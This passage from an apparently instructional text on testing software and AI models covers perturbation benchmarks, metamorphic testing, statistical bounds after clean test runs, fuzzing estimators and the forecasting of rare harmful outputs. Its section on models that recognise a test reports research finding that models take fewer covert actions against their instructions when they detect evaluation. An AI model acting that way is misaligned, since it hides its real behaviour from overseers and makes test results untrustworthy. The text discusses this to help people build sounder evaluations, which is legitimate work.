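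In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues defended a significance test that treats the score on the original 100 questions as exact. They accepted that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but thought extensive statistical testing would add little to the paper. Their defence of the test is unconvincing because a score based on 100 questions is uncertain by several points.

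*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models, using a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change before correction for the number of models tested. The new questions contained larger numbers, and after allowing for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. For the small model Phi-2, the difference also disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the calculation. Apparently it could still work out the right steps but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

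The statistical criticism does not explain the NoOp results, which were significantly worse for every model. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The NoOp questions can be ambiguous, however. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new test of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements, meant to be irrelevant, for 945 questions. Across all 945, the models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged that only 117 of the statements were irrelevant. On those 117 questions, accuracy fell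 by at most two points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that ambiguity can produce a large apparent failure, but it doesn't show that newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant statements, because the older GPT-4o also passed the filtered test. The filter may also have favoured the models, because a statement that GPT-5.5 classifies as irrelevant is probably easy for other models to ignore. People should have chosen the questions instead. With only 117 questions, the test could also have missed a fall of two or three points.

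### Problems that need a different method

Changing the numbers in a problem usually doesn't change the method of solution. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a small edit makes the original method fail. Twelve PhD students changed 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. The original method still solved the simple version, while the hard version required a different one. Both versions had different answers from the original problem, so a memorised answer would be wrong.

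For example, in one original problem, ten people sit round a table and three are picked at random. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. Of the 720 ways to pick three presenters in order, 20 meet this condition, so the chance is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in about half of 20 runs. In about three of the ten wrong runs, it treated the new condition as the old one and reasoned towards 1/12.

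The next table gives the accuracy of four of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Original | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Part of the fall in the last column must come from difficulty, because Huang and colleagues deliberately made those problems harder. To estimate how often the models failed because they used the old method, they inspected 20 errors by hand and attributed 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. With a sample of only 20, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths. A better control would be new problems that are just as hard but do not resemble any well-known problem. If a model did much better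 on those, the resemblance likely caused its errors.

A simple change can also reveal memorisation when the tester knows which problems were available for training. These problems come from a dataset with a published training part and a separate test part. An older model, MetaMath-13B, solved 32.3 per cent of the original training problems but only 7.3 per cent after a simple change. On the test problems, it scored 5.2 per cent before the change and 7.8 per cent after. Its score on the original training problems therefore greatly overstated its ability to solve similar ones.

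### Half a million changed inputs

Hard variants need experts to write them, but software can make simple changes to almost any text. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research and used 36 of them to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four tasks, including answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents the tool they used, which is open source and extensible.

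The researchers ran 561,267 tests, each comparing the outputs for an original input and its changed version. On average, 18 per cent broke the required relation, but the rate differed greatly between relations.

| Change to the input | Required effect on the output | Tests that broke the relation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 10% |
| Capitalise the text | Same | 10% |
| Paraphrase the text | Same | 17% |
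| Replace letters at random | Same | 23% |
| Add a negation | Different | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Different | 39% |

The first row is a baseline in which the outputs failed to match in a tenth of tests even though the input had not changed. Capitalisation had the same failure rate, so it may have had no effect, although the two rows cover somewhat different mixes of tasks. Its 10 per cent rate probably reflects random variation and errors in comparing the outputs rather than the model's sensitivity to capital letters.

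Many of the reported failures were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 by hand and judged 62 per cent to be real. If that share held for all reported failures, about 11 per cent of the tests would have exposed a real fault. The estimate is rough because they checked equal numbers of failures for each combination of relation, task and model rather than a random sample of all failures.

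The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. For example, the software misspelled "capital" so badly that the question became "What is the apitpul of Chile?" In other cases, the program that compared the outputs was wrong. For instance, it might treat "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of how Charles II was related to Charles I, although both are true.

Repeating the tests does not remove these false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Including the first run, 28 per cent failed all ten times, and 62 per cent failed at least six times. Among the failures checked by hand, 46 per cent of those caused by a faulty change to the input recurred on every run, compared with 21 per cent of real failures. A question that the change has made unreadable stays unreadable when the test is repeated, so testers have to check the changed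 question as well as rerun the test.

The method also missed many errors. The original answer was wrong in roughly 37 per cent of tests, but the relation failed in only about a quarter of those, because a model can give the same wrong answer to both versions of the question. Testers who have labelled answers should therefore keep using them alongside metamorphic relations.

### Removing the evidence

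If a question depends on an X-ray, a model that hasn't received the X-ray should say that it cannot answer. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, checked six leading models for this behavior on six medical benchmarks. The models often chose the right answer without the image. Trivial changes to the prompt could also reverse their answers, and some models gave convincing but false explanations of images they had not received.

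A model without a fault can still answer some questions correctly when the image is missing. On a multiple-choice test with five options, blind guessing gets a fifth of the questions right. On a 200-question test, that is about 40 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 6. A model that gets 90 right without any images must be doing more than guessing. The written case history may reveal the diagnosis, or the benchmark may be in the training data.

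Two further tests can help separate these explanations. One is to give doctors only the text. If they also get about 90 right, the questions are a poor test of reading images. The other is to replace the image with one from a patient who has a different diagnosis that also fits the text. A model that keeps its original answer is not using the image properly, even if it scores well on the ordinary benchmark.

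The prompt should also allow the model to decline to answer. If it requires one of five letters, the model may have to guess, and counting that guess as a failure would be unfair. The tester should run both versions of the prompt, since a model in a hospital will probably receive incomplete records.

### Unusual inputs for language models

Testing language models requires some additions to the list of unusual inputs for ordinary programs. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and some tokens are rare in the training data. Models may also receive hundreds of pages at once, text in several languages, or output from tools such as a price database. The next table applies these conditions to the parcel question.

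| Unusual input | Example | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Name the shop with an obscure username or a string of symbols | 180 |
| Very long context | Put the price in the middle of 300 pages of unrelated letters | 180 |
| Mixed languages | Give the price in Greek and ask the question in English | 180 |
| Malformed tool output | Have the price database return half a record, with the price cut off | The model says that it has no price |

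The first three changes should not affect the answer, and the fourth removes the information the answer depends on. For each, the tester should also run the unchanged question the same number of times. With a long context, the tester can vary the context's length and the price's position separately, because a model may find information at the start but miss it in the middle. The tester should also run boundary tests around the developer's stated maximum length.

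Malformed tool output deserves particular attention because developers may trust their own tools, as Cloudflare trusted its own feature file. Useful test inputs include an empty result, an error page and a price of −1. If the model answers 180 to any of these, the failure is serious because readers could not tell from the answer that the model had invented the price.

Cho and colleagues found that replacing letters with similar-looking digits, as in "p4rc3l", broke the relation in 11 per cent of tests, about the same as capitalisation. Replacing characters with special symbols broke it in 21 per cent. The difference suggests that testers should try several kinds of unusual text before deciding that a model can handle it.

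### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so being tested is itself a change in conditions. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish tests from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions against their instructions when they recognised that they were being tested. A tester can check for this by removing signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company name, while keeping the task the same. If the model's behaviour changes, the original result may not apply to ordinary use.

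## Judging failures and clean runs

When a test fails, either the output or the expected result may be wrong. When every test passes, the system may be reliable, or the tests may have been too few or too easy. The tester has to work out which explanation is right before anyone repairs, restricts or releases the system.

### Five questions about a failure

It saves work to ask these questions in order, because each one assumes an answer to those before it.

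1. Does the failure repeat? The tester runs the same input again under the same conditions. If a failure occurs in a tenth of runs, it takes 22 reruns to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing it again, so one clean rerun is no reason to dismiss it.
2. Is the input valid and within the operating range? If it is outside the range, the tester judges the output by what the statement of purpose requires there.
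3. Is the oracle right? The label or the expected result may be wrong. Reviewers rejected 44 per cent of a sample of bug reports that an AI agent had written about Python libraries.
4. Is the specification unclear? If the parcel program charges 5 for a weight of 0.00 kg, the shop has to decide whether that is a fault.
5. How many other inputs fail for the same reason?

A failure that does not repeat should stay on the record, because the conditions that caused it may return. For example, Cloudflare's network repeatedly recovered and failed as good and bad feature files alternated.

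The fifth question largely determines how urgent a repair is. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli give the failure rates of one experimental program at successive stages of repair. With two bugs removed, it failed on 10.7 per cent of inputs. Removing a third bug cut the rate to 0.26 per cent, and removing the next three only cut it to 0.08 per cent. A team that counted bugs would have valued these four repairs equally, although removing the third bug prevented nearly all the failures.

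A tester can find what failing inputs have in common by changing one feature at a time, as in shrinking. A learned model has no faulty line of code to find, so the tester can group similar failures and check the groups by retraining the model, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Example | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the cause | The programmer adds the rule for century years | Other inputs with the same cause, such as 1700 and 2100 |
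| Narrow the operating range | The hospitals exclude one scanner model | Whether anything stops staff from submitting its images |
| Add a runtime check | The software withholds its result for an unfamiliar image | How many unsuitable images get through, and how many suitable ones it stops |
| Retrain the model | The developer adds the failed images to the training data | Fresh images, including kinds that the model used to get right |

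When someone can identify the cause of a failure, repairing it is usually best. A programmer who adds "if the year is 1900, answer no" to a leap-year checker makes the failed test pass, but the checker is still wrong about 1700, 1800 and 2100.

Hodge and colleagues report that when safety engineers find an area the training data barely cover, they currently refine the requirements or narrow the operating range. Narrowing the range causes little trouble if a hospital can send the excluded X-rays to the ordinary queue. Excluding fog from a self-driving car's range is much less useful, because the car must still recognise fog and have somewhere safe to stop.

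A runtime check can enforce the range while the system is in use. A parcel program can apply an exact rule, such as rejecting anything over 30 kg, but for images the check is usually another learned model that estimates whether an input resembles the training data. The system also needs a way to handle rejected inputs. Hodge and colleagues describe one design in which software passes control to a separate safety controller if it predicts danger a short time ahead.

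### How reliable detectors of unfamiliar inputs are

These detectors are worse at catching unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data than very unfamiliar ones, though the former are where a tester most needs them. Hodge and colleagues call this gap an open problem. They cite a detector based on CLIP, a model trained on images and text, that recognised the harder kind with over 90 per cent accuracy. But it was given the names of the unfamiliar classes, which nobody would have for a truly unexpected input.

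A single accuracy figure would not show whether a detector is good enough, because accuracy depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chooses. Hodge and colleagues also found little work on verifying detectors in safety-critical settings. Making a detector sensitive to subtle differences in meaning can make it less tolerant of harmless noise.

Using a detector takes careful planning even if it is right 99 per cent of the time. Suppose 50 of 10,000 X-rays are unsuitable, and the detector is right about 99 per cent of both the suitable and the unsuitable ones. It will stop all but about one of the unsuitable images, but also about 100 suitable ones. About two thirds of the rejected images will therefore be suitable, and staff may start to override the check.

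A system can handle an unfamiliar input safely and fail on a familiar one. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing. If a classifier makes 50 errors and only 20 are on unfamiliar images, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images still leaves the other 30 errors. Testers should therefore measure how many failures remain in the whole system with the detector running, as well as how well the detector recognises unfamiliar inputs.

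### Why failures used for training need replacing

Suppose an image classifier gets 40 of 1,000 test images wrong, and its developer adds those 40 to the training data. The retrained model gets all 40 right, but it may have memorised them. The other 960 images cannot measure the improvement either, because the old model already got them all right.

The developer should run both models on a fresh sample. Suppose the old model gets 41 of 1,000 new images wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong, having corrected 25 of the old errors and introduced 14 others. Those 14 errors show that retraining can break things that used to work. The retraining may still have helped overall, but this sample isn't enough to tell, because a split at least as uneven as 25 to 14 would occur about 11 per cent of the time if the two models were equally good.

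The 40 original images are still worth keeping as regression tests, which check that an old failure has not returned, but they can't show how the model handles images it has never seen. Hodge and colleagues describe a development process in which only the training set is available while the model learns, and independent testers verify the finished model on separate data.

### What a clean run allows

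By the hit-chance formula, a system that fails on a share p of uses passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that this allows, at a million uses a day |
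|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, and the true rate may be zero. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on how likely the different rates were before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent.

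Medical researchers use the same calculation when a trial reveals no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm, as well as how many patients it studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much in software testing. If the oracle detects only half of failures, the true failure rate after 300 clean tests could be as high as about 2 per cent, rather than 1.

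Testers should also fix the number of tests in advance. A system that fails on 1 per cent of uses has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests in a batch. If a team runs ten such batches without changing the system, it has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one clean batch, which it could then report without mentioning the others.

When a programmer repairs a fault that a test found, the earlier passes belong to a different version, so the count of passes starts again. The repair probably helped, but a bad repair can add a new fault. Reliability-growth models use the earlier results by extrapolating from how the failure rate fell after past repairs. Butler and Finelli note that predicting the reliability of a corrected program is different from testing it.

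For the most demanding systems, no practical number of tests is enough. Butler and Finelli consider a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average, so observing a single failure would take about 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once. Reliability growth models did not make testing practical either. For six experimental programs, the predicted time to find the last bug that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

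Rarely used systems are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives an expected test time of 1.32 years for the same requirement. They consider this optimistic, because slow systems usually need longer for each input. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. He warns that teams that only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement would work.

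### Tests sampled from real use

The bound applies to the distribution of inputs the tester sampled from. In the parcel program that charges too much at exactly 10 kg, the fault affects one valid weight in 3,000, or 0.03 per cent. But customers tend to declare round weights, and if 4 per cent of them declare exactly 10 kg, the program overcharges 4 per cent of them.

Testing 100 randomly chosen real orders has about a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) of finding this fault, compared with about 3 per cent for 100 random weights. The boundary test at 10.00 kg always finds it but does not measure how often orders fail. The program also fails one of the six tests on either side of 2, 10 and 30 kg, but that 17 per cent is only the share of the tester's chosen cases that fail.

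The shop can get a failure rate by combining the boundary test with its order records, which show how many customers declare 10.00 kg. It needs to test a random sample of orders to get a rate for faults that nobody has found yet. Applying the 3/n rule to a clean run of deliberately difficult tests may not give a cautious result, because a list of difficult inputs can omit a common one. For example, a list of very heavy and very light parcels would omit 10.00 kg.

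Past orders are also an imperfect sample of future ones. Christmas may bring heavier parcels, and customers may start declaring 9.99 kg once they notice the overcharge. Small groups need their own bounds. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers can apply the 3/n rule to groups defined by age or sex. If 3,000 clean tests of an X-ray classifier include only 60 patients over 80, the bound is about 5 per cent for those patients, compared with 0.1 per cent for the whole sample.

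### Severe tests

Boundary tests and random samples can both be severe tests in Mayo's sense if they would very probably have exposed a false claim. Severity depends on the claim as well as the test, as the parcel program shows.

| Claim | Tests that all passed | Chance of at least one failure if the claim were false |
|---|---|---|
| The program charges the right price at 10.00 kg | One test at 10.00 kg | 100% |
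| The program charges the right price at 10.00 kg | 100 random valid weights | 3% |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 orders get a wrong price | 300 random orders | At least 95% |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 orders get a wrong price | 300 random orders | At least 26% |

These figures assume that the tester would notice every wrong price. Severity is harder to calculate when nobody can say how the system would behave if the claim were false. "The classifier is safe" could be false in many ways, and a test may be severe for some of them and useless for others. The tester has to break such a claim into specific ones, for example that the classifier ignores which scanner produced an image. The tester can then plant a known fault, as in mutation testing, and check whether the tests detect it.

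### Estimating what a fuzzer has not found

A fuzzer may run for days without a crash. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats the program's possible behaviours like species. Ecologists use the number of species they have seen only once or twice to estimate how many they have missed, and a tester can do the same with paths through a program.

In Böhme's example, a fuzzer ran for 12 hours on an image library and tried 63.6 million inputs. Exactly 447 paths had appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will take a new path is

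447 / 63,600,000 ≈ 7 in a million.

To see why, imagine removing one input from the record and adding it back as if it were new. It would count as a discovery only if no other input had taken its path. This is true of 447 of the 63.6 million inputs. A first crash would also count as a discovery, so the estimate serves as an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

After a day, the estimated chance that a single input would reveal a new path had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. But the fuzzer tried about 60 million inputs every 12 hours. If the chance had stayed constant, the fuzzer would have found almost 50 more paths in the next 12 hours.

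A related formula estimates the total number of paths. After a day, the estimate was roughly 5,200, of which the fuzzer had found about 98 per cent, and Böhme suggested that the researcher should probably stop. But after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the estimated total. It had still found no crashes, so stopping after a day would have missed none, but a researcher could clearly be too reassured by a figure of 98 per cent.

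One likely reason is that a guided fuzzer learns from earlier inputs, so its chance of reaching a given behaviour changes. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and propose estimators that account for it. Counting pieces of code instead of whole paths causes another problem, because one input can reach hundreds of new pieces at once.

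Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate the second problem with an imaginary program whose 100th run enters a long, rarely used section. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the Good-Turing estimate becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. Three runs do, so the estimate is 3/100, or 0.03.

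On eight real programs, Lee and Böhme's method had about a fifth of the old method's median error. The old method usually overestimated the risk, which wastes testing time but does not create false confidence. If a team stopped testing once the estimated risk fell below a set limit, the old method would waste about seven times as much time as the new one.

The reliability of estimates of the total is still unsettled, because nobody knows how much of a large real program is reachable. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose to test the estimators on large artificial programs where the reachable amount is known. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to check a rule for when to trust an estimate,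 which is only once the number of items seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. In Böhme's example, 95 items had been seen exactly once after a day and 42 exactly twice, so under this rule the researcher would have had to wait.

All these estimates cover only the inputs the fuzzer can generate and the faults it can detect. If it never produces images above a certain size, a crash on larger ones does not affect the estimate.

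### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A language model may give safe answers to 1,000 test questions and still give a harmful one when millions of people use it. After 1,000 clean tests, the 3/n rule would allow up to 300 failures in 100,000 uses, but it counts every pass equally. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measure how close each question came to producing a failure, much as a margin measures how close a control system came to failing.

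The researchers measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a given question produces the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by asking the same question many times, or calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the model. The researchers then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of questions increases.

Suppose the most dangerous question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of questions increases tenfold.

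| Number of questions | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set instead of to two points. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this pattern, but only far enough into the tail, and a small test set may not reach that far.

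They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 questions, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model seem safer than it is.

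A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 2 per cent could mean 0.2 or 20 per cent. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but ignores other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and looked for a telling keyword, the forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

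The extrapolation depends on several assumptions:

- The test questions come from the same source as the questions in real use. People who adapt their attacks to the model's answers break this assumption.
- The pattern continues beyond the range tested. Jones and colleagues checked it for at most a thousandfold increase, and they suggest, without testing it, that it would extend to billions of questions.
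- The ten highest probabilities are typical. Another test set could have a different top ten and give a different forecast.
- The model behaves in the test as it does in use, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test.

Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst question.

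### A rule for stopping

A team can stop testing when the final version has passed a severe test for each serious fault the team can name, a random sample of real use has put the upper bound on the failure rate below the highest acceptable rate, and further tests would cost more than the harm they could rule out. The team should set the highest acceptable rate before testing begins, based on how much harm one failure would do and how many uses it expects.

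Where failures cost only money, a simple calculation can suggest the size of the sample. Let c be the cost of checking one case, L the loss from one failure and U the expected number of uses. After n clean tests, the cost of testing plus the largest loss that the bound allows is about

cn + 3LU / n,

which is lowest when n = √(3LU / c). Suppose the parcel shop expects 365,000 orders a year, a typical wrong price costs 6, and checking an order costs 1. The formula gives about 2,560 orders, and the shop might round this up to 3,000. Another 3,000 checks would cost 3,000 and could at best halve a possible yearly loss of about 2,190.

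The formula is cautious because it uses the worst plausible failure rate instead of the most likely one. It is unsuitable when a failure could kill someone, because the team must then set the acceptable rate first, whatever the tests cost. If that rate is one failure in 10 million uses, the team needs about 30 million clean tests. A team that cannot run that many should not claim to have shown the rate by testing. It can instead limit what the system does, have a person check the results, or find other evidence of safety.

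The team should then write down what it still doesn't know. The parcel shop's record might read: "The final version charged the right price at every boundary weight and for 3,000 orders drawn at random from last month. At 95 per cent confidence, it gets fewer than one order in 1,000 wrong, which could still mean 365 wrong prices a year, costing about 2,190. The sample contained no Christmas orders and no weights entered in pounds."
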